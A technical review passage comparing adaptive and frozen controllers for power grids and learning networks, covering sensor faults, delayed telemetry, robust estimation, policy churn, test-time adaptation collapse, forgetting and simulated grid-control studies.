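Adaptation helps when an instrument reports only half of every error. A frozen controller with b̂ equal to b removes half the remaining error at each step, so an error of 100 megawatts falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. A learning controller measures half the change it expected from its moves and reduces b̂ to b/2. Its move is then −(e/2)/(b/2), or −e/b, which removes the whole error. The controller does not detect the fault, but the reported error and b̂ are both half their true values, so the two mistakes cancel.

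The sensor's error and the error in b̂ stop cancelling when someone repairs the sensor. The controller then reads the full error but still has b̂ at b/2, so its next move turns an error of 40 into −40. It has to re-estimate b before it can settle, whereas the frozen controller is correct immediately.

Adaptation harms the system when the two uses of the data differ. Suppose the battery's controller acts once a minute on settled readings, but its learner records the response a few seconds after each move. Normally the new flow has arrived by then. During the disruption the link slows down, and the learner records only a fraction f of each response, so b̂ becomes f × b and the next error is

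```
e − b × e / (f × b) = (1 − 1/f) e
```

A frozen controller with the correct b̂ would remove the error in one move. The learning controller does this instead:

| Fraction recorded, f | Multiplier | Error at start | After 1 move | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 100 | −25 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 100 | −150 | 225 | −338 |

The learner always records the same fraction of each response, so it makes the same wrong estimate however large the response is. The growing errors therefore do not help the controller recover, unlike in the burst example, where large swings supplied information that the calm data lacked.

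If the delay is known, the learner can simply pair each action with the reading that reflects its full effect. *Adaptive Control* recommends that a controller that needs half a sampling period or more to calculate its action send the action one period later, and that the designer include that extra step in the learned model. The delay on a congested link varies, so the learner needs a reliable timestamp on every reading. An analyst will miss the effect of delay entirely if the simulated learner reads the true condition instead of simulated telemetry.

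### What corrupted records can do

Control theorists have studied a worse case, in which someone deliberately alters the records from which a controller is computed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, simulated linear systems with one input and one output and found that small, well-chosen changes to the records could badly degrade the resulting controller and even make the system unstable. They assumed the attacker knew the design method but not the system. Altered records sometimes did more harm when the original experiment had varied the system more strongly, so strong excitation did not protect the controller.

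King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, showed that a learner trained on altered sensor records can adopt almost exactly the policy the intruder wants. Their systems were also linear, small and simulated, and they assumed the intruder fully knew the learning procedure.

An attack can cause instability even if that assumption does not hold. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an intruder can alter records so that any method that computes a linear controller to stabilise the system they describe will produce one that destabilises the real system. The intruder needs to know neither the system nor the method. The proof assumes a linear system, sensors for its whole state and well-excited original data. Simulations with and without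 measurement noise agreed with the proof. The altered records can still look like the behaviour of some ordinary system, so a check for internal contradictions may not detect them.

In all of this work, the alteration happens before the controller goes into service. The results show what is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens, and an accidental fault is not optimised to do harm. But a company that retrains on stored telemetry during a long disruption relies on its records in the same way. Before switching to the new version, it could make a few small control changes on the real system and compare the responses with those predicted from the records.

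Much other work on hostile interference in grids concerns attacks on equipment. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes a program that learned which simulated line disconnections did the most damage. Training against it made a competition-winning grid controller more resilient, but such training prepares a controller for lost lines, not false records.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to learning in operation. The controllers start from a policy trained on stored data and keep learning on simulated benchmark tasks. The data are clean while the controller interacts with the simulation, but are corrupted when the system stores them for learning. He and colleagues found that corruption led the policy to give small probabilities to many poor actions, so the controller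 explored badly. In their example, an existing remedy that limits the influence of large errors on the estimated values of actions steadied those values but scattered the policy's actions further.

Their own method keeps the original policy frozen beside the learning one. Both propose an action, and the controller chooses between them according to estimated value, with a heavy penalty for poor actions that a policy rarely takes. The method scored about 13.6 per cent higher than the same arrangement without the penalty. The frozen policy limits the harm from bad updates. However, the value estimates used to choose between the policies also come from corrupted data, and a disruption may leave the controller without clean live readings.

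### Checking readings before learning from them

Some false readings contradict basic physics. In the stuck-meter example, two lines appear to carry 900 megawatts each while the battery supplies 600, which adds up to 2,400 megawatts for a city that uses 1,800. An independent measurement of the city's demand would expose the fault at once, unless the demand meter is on the same dead link.

Other checks look for unusual patterns in the readings. *Online Detection of Low-Quality Synchrophasor Data Considering Frequency Similarity* (2020) describes one for synchrophasors, which are precisely timed measurements of voltage and current across a grid. The method examines how the readings vary over time and which frequencies they contain. It needs no prior training and is meant to work during events as well as in normal operation. The paper's case studies favoured it for less obvious data errors such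 as random spikes and false data. Real recordings are harder to check because switching operations, energising a transformer and saturated instruments can all hide a genuine grid fault or look like one, as Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues point out in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026). A check that rejects everything unusual would therefore discard much of what the controller needs to learn.

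Checks also miss cases that their designers did not foresee. SecurityWeek reported Google's explanation of a large outage in December 2020, in which leftover parts of an old system wrongly reported that the service managing user accounts was using no resources. An automated system then cut the service's resource allowance. Google had safety checks against unintended cuts, but they did not cover a reported load of zero for a single service. A grace period delayed the cut, so the wrong figure had little effect at first.

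A system that receives late data can act on them or reject them. For security reasons, Google's account service rejected requests when it detected outdated data. Under such a rule, delayed data lead to refused service. The company's permission system instead ran on stale data for about fourteen hours in March 2020 (Google Cloud, 2020). Neither system was a learning controller, which could also act on a late reading without learning from it.

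### Estimates that tolerate some bad readings

Robust estimation keeps the data but reduces the influence of readings that don't fit. Suppose the battery controller stores ten fresh estimates of b, eight of them correct at 0.5 and two of them zero because the meter stuck. Their average is 0.4, which gives a multiplier of −0.25. Their median is 0.5, which lets the controller remove the error in one move. If the meter was stuck for six of the ten, the median is zero, which is further from the correct value than the average of 0.2.

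The theory has similar limits. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, fit a linear model to one long record after setting aside the readings that fit worst. Each bad reading spoils two steps, the one that leads to it and the one that starts from it. They assume that the system is stable, that the number of bad readings is known, and that bad readings occur independently of the system's condition. Their tests use synthetic data. In a disruption, nobody knows the number of bad readings, and instruments tend to fail when conditions are worst.

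They also prove an error bound for a related method that estimates the corruption along with the model. If s of T readings are bad and the system has n state variables, the part of the bound due to corruption is proportional to √(n × s/T), up to logarithmic factors. A longer record with the same share of bad readings does not reduce this part. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) also finds an extra error that grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction. Its method compares many separate recordings of the system, but an unprecedented event provides only one.

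According to *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026), an estimator that minimises absolute errors can recover the true model exactly if disturbances to the system are zero more than half the time, but not if noise is always present. The paper's alternative squares small errors and limits the weight of large ones, which keeps the remaining error within a constant multiple of a chosen threshold.

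A disruption adds another difficulty because the correct new data are at first in the minority. When the city loses one of its three lines, b jumps from 0.33 to 0.5. If three of the ten stored estimates come from after the failure, the median is still 0.33, so the robust controller in effect treats the correct new estimates as outliers. The average, 0.38, is closer to the true value. An estimator that tolerates more bad data takes longer to reflect a real change.

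### Suspending learning when the data look wrong

A controller can also stop learning and continue to act. *Adaptive Control* describes a method that multiplies each update by 1 when the data seem informative and by 0 when they do not. The book treats the monitoring of learning as a third layer above control and adaptation. The threshold for informative data involves the same trade-off as a dead zone, and the book describes choosing it as critical and dependent on the problem.

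The same book recommends making the controller learn faster when its monitor detects a large change in the system. A large surprise can therefore require opposite responses, depending on whether a line or a meter has failed. The table starts with an error of 100 megawatts and b̂ = 0.33, the correct value for three lines.

| What happened | Fresh estimate of b | Next error if the controller accepts it | Next error if learning stays suspended |
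|---|---|---|---|
| One line lost, readings correct | 0.50 | 0 | −50 |
| Two lines lost, readings correct | 1.00 | 0 | −200 |
| No line lost, readings halved | 0.17 | 0 | 50 |
| No line lost, 80 per cent of response recorded | 0.27 | −25 | 0 |
| No line lost, 40 per cent of response recorded | 0.13 | −150 | 0 |

If the rule suspends learning whenever a new estimate differs from the old one by more than a factor of two, it correctly blocks the last case but misses the 80 per cent case, which does little harm. When two lines fail, the rule wrongly suspends learning, so the controller keeps an outdated estimate and its error doubles at every step.

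In this controller, an estimate that is too high only makes the corrections small, while one less than half the true value makes the error grow. A rule that accepts increases in b̂ at once and blocks decreases would keep the error shrinking in all five cases. But when an operator disconnects a suburb by hand, the battery looks more effective than it is and b̂ rises. Because the rule blocks every decrease, these mistakes accumulate and the controller gets steadily slower. A controller with many parameters may have no direction in which a wrong estimate is safe.

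False alarms matter more when learning takes long to resume. If a check wrongly rejects one reading in a hundred, a single instrument would set off about one false alarm in the last seven minutes of a cascade like the one in 2003, and a ten-minute suspension could then last for most of the remaining time. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) uses a reset delay of 24 hours in a detector that has to distinguish developing faults in ship motors from slow changes in normal behaviour. The paper sets the detector using prior knowledge, including that the fault it studied took about two hours to become catastrophic. Operators have no such figure for an event that has never happened before. The paper also plots the share of faults caught against the time taken to detect them. A rule for suspending learning needs the same comparison, because the controller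 learns from bad data until the fault is detected.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, described an outage on 18 November 2025 that shows that stopping the updates may not be enough. The company uses a machine-learning model to score whether requests come from bots, and it rebuilt the model's file of input features every five minutes. After a change to database permissions, some rebuilds produced a file with more than 200 features, which exceeded the software's limit and caused it to fail. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

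Errors began at 11:28. Engineers stopped the rebuilds at 14:24 and had an earlier good file in place by 14:30. The model was not relearning, but a learning controller would need the same two steps, because stopping updates does not undo damage already done to the parameters. Its operator has to keep snapshots and know when the bad data began. An automatic rule that resumed updates whenever the system looked healthy would have restarted them between bad files. Leakage and projection can limit the damage in the meantime, but neither restores the earlier parameters.

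### A frozen policy with better readings

Operators can avoid learning from bad data by freezing the policy and improving its inputs. A mild way to improve them is to give doubtful signals less weight. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes adaptive Kalman filters, which blend a prediction with a measurement and give the measurement less weight as it deteriorates. If the prediction is 780 megawatts, the meter shows 900 and the filter weights both equally, the estimate is 840. Tripling the assumed variance of the meter's error lowers the estimate to 810.

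Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, measured how much a more elaborate filter helps a controller. Their simulated grid has 36 substations, 59 lines and one large storage device. Lines trip after 30 minutes of overload. For the demand at each location, the controller receives either an uncorrected forecast, that forecast after the filter has corrected it with noisy measurements, or the true demand. The filter projects 50 possible versions of the demand forward in time and adjusts them as measurements arrive. Each paired comparison uses the same random demand.

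With a simple fixed rule for the generators, the grid survived for an average of 4.6 days when the rule used the forecast, 7.8 days when it used the filtered estimate and 8.8 days when it used the true demand. The filter reduced the typical error at each location by only about 20 per cent. Results varied widely among the 15 scenarios.

Hu and colleagues then trained five neural-network policies on true demand and froze them. Under ordinary conditions every run lasted the full 10.4 days, so they compared a score that also penalises overloads, line trips and poor use of storage. They also tested the same frozen policies with the common swings in demand made 1.4 times as large.

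| Demand data the frozen policies received | Score, ordinary demand | Score, larger swings | Runs that lasted the full period, larger swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 2,769 | 2,473 | 45 of 50 |
| Filtered estimate | 2,859 | 2,751 | 48 of 50 |
| True demand | 2,913 | 2,809 | 49 of 50 |

The filter closed about 63 per cent of the gap between forecast and truth under ordinary demand and 83 per cent under the larger swings. The 50 runs share ten demand patterns, and the filter improved the average score in nine. The difference in survival is too small to mean much.

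Accurate data did not make up for a poor policy. In the environment used for the neural networks, a simple rule that matched generation to the true demand lasted 7.3 days on average. A rule that also kept the storage near half full lasted the whole period in all five scenarios.

The study also leaves out the faults that a disruption is most likely to produce. Its measurement errors are random and average zero, and the filter is given their size. No meter gets stuck, drifts, stops reporting or reports late, and the harder test does not add line outages or remove measurements. Hu and colleagues did not compare their frozen policies with learning ones, so their results show the value of better data but not whether freezing a policy is better than letting it adapt.

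Adding such a filter to a learning controller could make the controller oscillate, because a filter that does not account for the battery's own moves treats part of each response as noise and passes it on gradually. If the filter has passed on half the response when the learner records it, f is 0.5, and a controller that acts on settled estimates will oscillate indefinitely. The frozen policies avoided this because they learned nothing from the filter's output and the demand it estimated did not depend on their actions. Hu and colleagues propose training with the filter inside the learning loop as future work.

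## Experiments on neural networks that update while in use

Few experiments have tested a frozen network and a learning one on the same failure of a physical system. Most controlled evidence about networks that update in use comes from image classifiers and programs that play video games, where researchers can compare a network with a copy of itself from one update earlier.

### What a single update changes

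In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the Q-values and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Each update adjusts the network's weights to better fit a small batch of stored experience. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this changes the preferred action. They trained two agents on 15 Atari games and compared each network's preferences with those of a copy one update older, in situations drawn from the agent's stored experience. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of situations for DoubleDQN and about 6 per cent for R2D2, which has a recurrent network and uses much larger batches. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of situations, the median answer was 1,000.

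Much of this churn does not improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, an update still changed about 5 per cent of the agent's preferred actions. Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. Churn stayed high when they kept the source of the data fixed, and when they replaced the agent's shifting estimates with the returns it had received. It fell sharply when they reduced the learning part of the network to a linear function. It also fell under an algorithm that widens the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, so near-ties between actions explain part of the churn.

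If a controller updates once a minute with 9 per cent churn, its preferred action in a typical situation would change about five times during a one-hour cascade, even if no update contained data from the event. Many of these changes would be harmless because they would be between actions of nearly equal value. But churn also affects situations outside the batch, and batches from calm operation contain no emergencies, so the controller's emergency responses can shift with no data to correct them. Schaul and colleagues measured churn only in situations the agent had met, so the size of this effect is unknown.

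In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) found churn in three other widely used algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. PPO limits how far an update can move the policy, but only in the situations in the batch, so the policy can move further in others. Churn also compounds, because distorted value estimates bias the next change to the policy, which biases the next estimates. They reduced churn by penalising changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch. On a simulated four-legged robot with a network four times the usual width, this raised PPO's average final score from 3,014 to 4,917.

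Churn also helps agents explore. When Schaul and colleagues removed the agents' deliberate random actions, the agents still learned well in many games because their changing preferences gave them varied experience. Performance collapsed in most games when the agents also acted from a rarely refreshed copy of the network, which kept most of the churn out of their actions. In control terms, churn supplies excitation, so an operator who steadies a controller by refreshing its acting copy only occasionally may also deprive it of informative data.

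The effect of one update on performance depends on which data the batch contains. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) started from one trained PPO controller, updated it separately with many different batches, and measured the score after each update. For a simulated two-legged walker, these scores had a standard deviation of 799. A modified algorithm that discourages extreme outcomes cut this to 196, but for a simulated runner it raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413. An analyst can run the same test on a simulated controller by copying its state just before an update and repeating that update with different random batches.

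The harm from an update may also appear many rounds later. In a navigation task in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), PPO's performance collapsed at round 80. The network had begun to overestimate the value of positions along one wall at about round 50, and by round 60 the policy had learned to avoid the room on the best route. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it avoided the collapse. A simulation started from the network's weights at round 70 would reproduce the collapse, but the updates that caused it would have happened before the simulated event.

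Replacing a controller with a retrained version can change its behaviour even more, because training with different random draws produces different policies. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such policies can reach similar scores and still fail in different ways. Their method keeps separately trained versions closer together by making a policy act more randomly wherever its value estimates are uncertain. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between versions by up to two orders of magnitude but required modestly more training data. Without such a method, an operator cannot assume that a new version with the same test score will handle a disruption like the old one.

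### Learning from a stream without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on the unlabeled images it receives in use. A common method, Tent, adjusts a small set of weights to make the network more confident in its predictions. This helps when fog or blur has made the images unlike the training data, as long as most of the predictions are right. If many are wrong, the updates reinforce the errors until the network assigns almost every image to a few classes.

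In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how long the benefit lasts. They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times longer than the usual test, in which one kind of corruption gradually changes into another. The classifiers updated after every 64 images, or about 117,000 times per stream. The table gives the percentage of images that a standard network classified correctly.

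| Method | Usual test, 750,000 images | Long stream, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| ETA, which updates only on confident and varied predictions | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA, which also holds weights near their starting values | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| ETA with a full reset every 1,000 updates (RDumb) | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA more than doubled the frozen network's accuracy on the usual test and showed no sign of trouble, but on the longer stream it ended up far less accurate than the frozen network. EATA was the only earlier method that Press and colleagues classed as surviving, but with a different type of network it reached only 38.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 42.0 for the frozen network and 50.2 for resetting.

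The number of updates since a controller's last reset therefore matters more than the length of the event. At one update a minute, 117,000 updates take 81 days, so this kind of collapse is unlikely to develop within an hour. But a controller that has been adapting for months may already be close to collapse when the event begins.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) confirmed the long-run collapse on other kinds of image change, such as drawings and paintings in place of photographs, and in newer methods that should in theory prevent it. It also found that accuracy drops sharply immediately after each reset, because a reset discards useful learning along with the errors. For example, the battery controller that had raised K from 0.8 to 2.2 after an earlier incident would lose the city if a scheduled reset returned K to 0.8 during the next one.

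Newer methods reset the network only when a reset seems necessary. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its long-run average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. On the hardest long streams, where a frozen network gets 1.5 per cent of images right, this improved on the best earlier method by 44 per cent. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when it detects drift in the predictions, and gained 2 to 3 percentage points over fixed resets in nine runs of a million images each.

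A real disruption could set off this kind of trigger by mistake. If most lines on a grid are overloaded, a classifier that correctly labels them "overloaded" will concentrate its predictions in one class, just as a collapsing classifier does. The trigger would then erase what the network had learned from the event while it was still going on.

### Forgetting ordinary conditions

A controller that adapts well to a disruption can perform badly when the disruption ends, because training on new conditions overwrites the weights that handled the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space that differ only in angle, one kind after another, for 500,000 steps each.

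PPO discards its data after each round of updates, and its success in perpendicular spaces dropped drastically soon after training moved to spaces angled at 25 degrees. Drama, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and trains inside that model, lost the skill in the same way. SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million because it stores its latest million steps and keeps learning from them. By that point, the first task's share of the stored data had fallen from half to a quarter.

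When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, each algorithm did about as well on each task as when it trained on that task alone, so the network was large enough for all four. Agents that started with parallel parking, the hardest task, did worse on the easier ones afterwards. Two controllers that have met the same conditions in a different order may therefore respond differently to the next event.

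Whether a controller forgets during an event depends on how much of its stored data the event replaces. A store of one million readings, filled at one reading every four seconds, covers 46 days. A one-hour cascade replaces 900 readings, less than 0.1% of the store, so ordinary conditions remain well represented. An eight-week lockdown replaces all of them. If forgetting set in when a quarter of the old data was left, as it did for SAC, it would begin after about 35 days. A controller like PPO has no such delay. However, the old data that protect ordinary behaviour also slow down learning about the event.

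Elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In Nolle and colleagues' test, it helped PPO only slightly. By the end of training, the success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without it and 76 with its best settings. A stronger penalty also made new tasks harder to learn. If a disruption has a clear end, restoring the snapshot from before the event afterwards may be simpler, provided the system returns to its earlier condition.

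### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, an effect called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on thousands of image-classification tasks in sequence and found severe loss of plasticity. The journal article that followed, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), concluded that standard methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps reinitialising a few selected units during ordinary training.

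Reinforcement learning agents also lose the ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced this decline in two Q-learning agents to their activations. After the environment had changed repeatedly, only a tiny fraction of the network's units still gave a nonzero output. Changing the function that each unit computes restored much of the ability to learn, but it did not stop the agents from forgetting.

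*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that is closer to a disrupted controller. A PPO controller balances a pole on a moving cart while its readings carry a random offset, which resembles a series of biased instruments. Each of the ten offsets stays fixed for a while before the next replaces it. A controller that kept learning throughout averaged a score of 62, while one that restarted from random weights at each change averaged 300. Adding a penalty that pulls weights back towards their initial values, a form of the leakage used in adaptive control, raised the continuing controller's score to 266.

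Restarting is not always best. Tang and colleagues also trained agents on 16 video games, each with a sequence of five levels. The total score was 55 with plain continued learning, 71 with restarts and 102 with continued learning plus a penalty on churn, so what the agents retained from earlier levels helped on later ones. The benefit of restarting seems to depend on how much the old and new conditions have in common, which an operator may not know early in an event.

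Fixes for plasticity loss also transfer poorly between algorithms. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that in algorithms that learn only from fresh data, several published fixes failed and some did worse than no fix, while a group they call "regenerative" methods worked consistently. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) addresses the performance drop that follows a reset by keeping two networks, one that acts and one that learns from the first one's experience. At fixed intervals, the method resets the acting network and swaps the roles, so a freshly reset network never controls the system.

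Networks lose plasticity over a much longer period than most disruptions last, so a disruption is unlikely to cause the loss. It may instead expose a loss that built up over years of operation. A controller with little plasticity may perform well in calm conditions because it has nothing new to learn. If an analyst trains a fresh copy for the simulation, the copy will be more able to adapt than the real controller. Starting from the real controller's weights and optimiser state avoids this problem. Comparing that run with one that starts from a fresh copy shows how much the controller's age matters.

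### Adapting with fixed weights

Some networks adapt without changing their weights. Many image classifiers rescale their internal signals by an average and a spread recorded during training. One method in Press and colleagues' comparison recalculates both from each batch of 64 images, without changing any weights. It classified 27.9 per cent of images correctly on the medium long stream, against 17.3 per cent for the frozen network, and beat the frozen network on all five benchmarks. It cannot accumulate errors, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

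The method would suit a controller less well than an image classifier. If the last 64 flow readings all showed an overload, subtracting their average would remove the overload from the signal. An image classifier can discard fog in this way because it only needs to identify the object in the picture.

Networks that keep a longer record can carry an error forward. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses a model with fixed weights that reads a growing record of its own actions and rewards and adjusts its choices based on that record. The paper compares two runs that use the same random numbers and are identical until one reward differs. It proves that the expected effect of that change fades to zero, provided the influence of each new reward starts small enough and shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds.

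A plain running average behaves like this. After 100 readings, one reading that is wrong by 50 megawatts shifts the average by only 0.5 megawatts, and its influence continues to shrink. But after a real change, the average needs another 100 readings to move halfway to the new value. A memory that gives each new reading a fixed weight of one tenth responds faster to real changes but is more affected by a bad reading at first. It moves halfway to the new value in about seven readings, while the same bad reading shifts it by 5 megawatts at first and by about 0.6 after twenty more readings. The theorem covers a single disturbed reward, but a stuck meter disturbs every reward, and neither kind of memory removes a persistent error.

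### From images and games to controllers

A controller usually observes the results of its actions, whereas an image classifier is not told when its predictions are wrong. The battery controller can detect that the flow has not fallen as expected, so it is less likely than Tent to reinforce its own mistakes, as long as its telemetry works. However, its actions also determine the data it receives, while a classifier's predictions do not change the next image. The controller can therefore run into the shortage of excitation that precedes a burst.

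*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tests learning through a sudden change in a setting where actions do affect later data. Agents search for a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and learn for 400 episodes, with a change at episode 250. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, the success rate of DQN, a Q-learning agent, averaged about 55 percentage points below that of an undisturbed run over the remaining 150 episodes. PPO declined only slightly and almost caught up. When the obstacles began to move, PPO was affected most and DQN recovered nearly all its earlier performance. No algorithm was best for every change, so a test of one algorithm under one kind of disruption is weak evidence about other combinations.

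Wibowo and colleagues compared the disturbed agents with undisturbed ones but not with agents that stopped learning at episode 250, so their results do not show how much the continued learning helped. They also tabulate a published test of a frozen PPO controller for a simulated runner. Random noise in its readings cut its score by 84 per cent, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it by 34 per cent. Freezing a controller can thus also reduce performance, particularly when its instruments degrade.

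Training a new version in the background carries a risk that live learning does not. Schaul and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers copied a well-performing agent and kept training the copy on data generated by the original. The copy became unstable and could collapse, even though all its data came from a good policy. A likely reason is that the copy never acted, so the data never included its own mistakes. A company creates the same conditions when it retrains a controller on logs from the version in service.

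Games also restart after a failure, and researchers report average scores over many attempts. An agent that loses one game in twenty because of a bad update can still have an excellent average, and its next updates can correct the fault. A grid controller that makes the same bad update during a cascade may have no later attempt.

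## Simulated power grids and radio networks with adapting controllers

Researchers can restart a simulated grid after a failure, so they can run a controller through the same line loss many times. Several groups have done this with controllers they call adaptive, but they use the word in two ways. In some studies, the controller's parameters change during the simulated event. In others, researchers train a policy on many simulated events, freeze it, and call it adaptive because it can handle events somewhat different from those in training.

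### Learning the layout of a network while controlling it

Distribution networks, which carry power from a substation to customers, change layout as operators open and close switches, and the operator's map may be wrong. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*, tested a controller that starts without a correct map. Their simulated network copies a 56-bus system of the utility Southern California Edison, where a bus is a point at which lines, customers or generators connect. The controller keeps voltages within 5 per cent of normal by adjusting reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. It works from this equation:

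```
v(t+1) = v(t) + X u(t) + w(t)
```

Here v lists the squared voltages, u lists the changes in reactive power that the controller orders, and w is the effect of changing demand and sunshine. The matrix X describes how a change in reactive power at each bus affects the squared voltage at every bus, and it depends on the layout and properties of the lines. With 55 buses beyond the substation, X has 1,540 independent entries to learn.

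The update rule keeps the set of all matrices that could have produced the readings so far, given a limit on the size of w. Each new reading can only shrink this set. If the current estimate of X falls outside it, the controller moves the estimate to the nearest matrix still inside. The controller then chooses an action that should keep the voltages within limits for every matrix close to the estimate. If a voltage still goes out of limits, the estimate must have been well off, and the new reading rules out a sizeable part of the set. Yeh and colleagues prove from this that the number of violations is finite. But for the version of the rule in their experiments, the proven limit on that number has more than 2,400 digits, so only the simulations indicate how fast the controller learns.

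The simulations covered 24 hours in 14,400 six-second steps, with an update at every step. The table gives the number of steps on which at least one bus was out of limits, averaged over four random starting guesses. The linear simulation uses the equation above, and the nonlinear one is more realistic.

| What the controller knew at the start | Linear simulation | Nonlinear simulation |
|---|---|---|
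| Neither layout nor line properties | 662 | 16 |
| Layout of the first 14 buses | 917 | 0.5 |
| Layout and line properties of the first 14 buses | 1,086 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 88 | 0 |

The linear results were worse with partial knowledge, but the difference may be due to chance because the first row varied so much between starting guesses (a standard deviation of 435). As in the burst example, large errors were the most informative, so the estimate of X improved most when the voltages were furthest outside their limits.

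In the test closest to a disruption, Yeh and colleagues replaced two lines at hour 12 of the linear simulation. No single matrix can fit data from both layouts, so the set of candidate matrices becomes empty, and the controller detects the change. It then discards its data and restarts from the original set. The plot shows the estimate moving towards the new layout, but there is no count of violations after the change.

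This way of detecting a change depends on accurate readings. A large false reading would also empty the set and cause a needless restart. A small one could rule out the true matrix without emptying the set, and because the set never grows, the mistake would last until the next restart. The experiments withheld readings from seven buses but included no false ones. No run kept the controller on its wrong starting map all day, so the experiments measure how much worse the controller does when it doesn't know the layout, but not how much it gains by learning it.

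### Damping gains learned after one fault and used for the next

After a fault on a large grid, groups of generators can swing against each other for several seconds. Wide-area damping control uses measurements from distant generators to reduce these swings. Its gains come from a model of the grid that may be years old. *Sparse Wide-Area Control of Power Systems using Data-driven Reinforcement Learning* (Fallah Dizche, Chakrabortty and Duel-Hallen, 2018) simulates a controller that relearns its gains after a fault. The simulation uses a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses and ten generators, and the controller has 675 gains to set.

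The operator's model is wrong because more than 1,100 of the grid's parameters were changed at random, by up to 70 per cent in one test and up to 100 per cent in another. The controller starts with the gains that suit the outdated model. For the first two seconds it adds a test signal to its actions to excite the grid, and updates its gains as the generators swing. When the gains stop changing, it freezes them and uses them for later faults.

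The table compares the learner with a frozen controller that keeps the outdated gains. Each figure is the extra cost relative to an ideal controller that knows the grid exactly. Cost combines the size of the swings and the control effort over ten seconds. One version of the learner can use at most 300 gains, to reduce communication.

| Controller | First fault, 70% error | First fault, 100% error | Later faults, 70% error | Later faults, 100% error |
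|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated gains, frozen | 13.7% | Unstable | 16.6% | Unstable |
| Learned, 300 gains | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Learned, all 675 gains | 1.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

This comparison is close to a matched run with adaptation off, because both controllers start with the same gains and face the same fault. Learning helped modestly when the model was moderately wrong and decisively when it was badly wrong. The starting gains also mattered, because learning from random gains would have taken hours, according to Fallah Dizche and colleagues, and the swings would have damped out or broken up the grid long before that.

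The simulation assumes that the learner has accurate estimates of every generator's condition, that the communication network survives the fault, and that the grid does not change between faults. The last assumption is reasonable for two lightning strikes an hour apart on lines that both return to service. In a cascade, each lost line stays out, so the gains learned after one loss are outdated by the next. The figures for the first fault are therefore the better guide to a cascade, and the controller would have to add its test signal again after every loss. The grid model is also linear and has no protective relays, so "unstable" means that the calculated swings grow without limit, whereas on a real grid generators would start to disconnect.

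### Choosing among three frozen controllers

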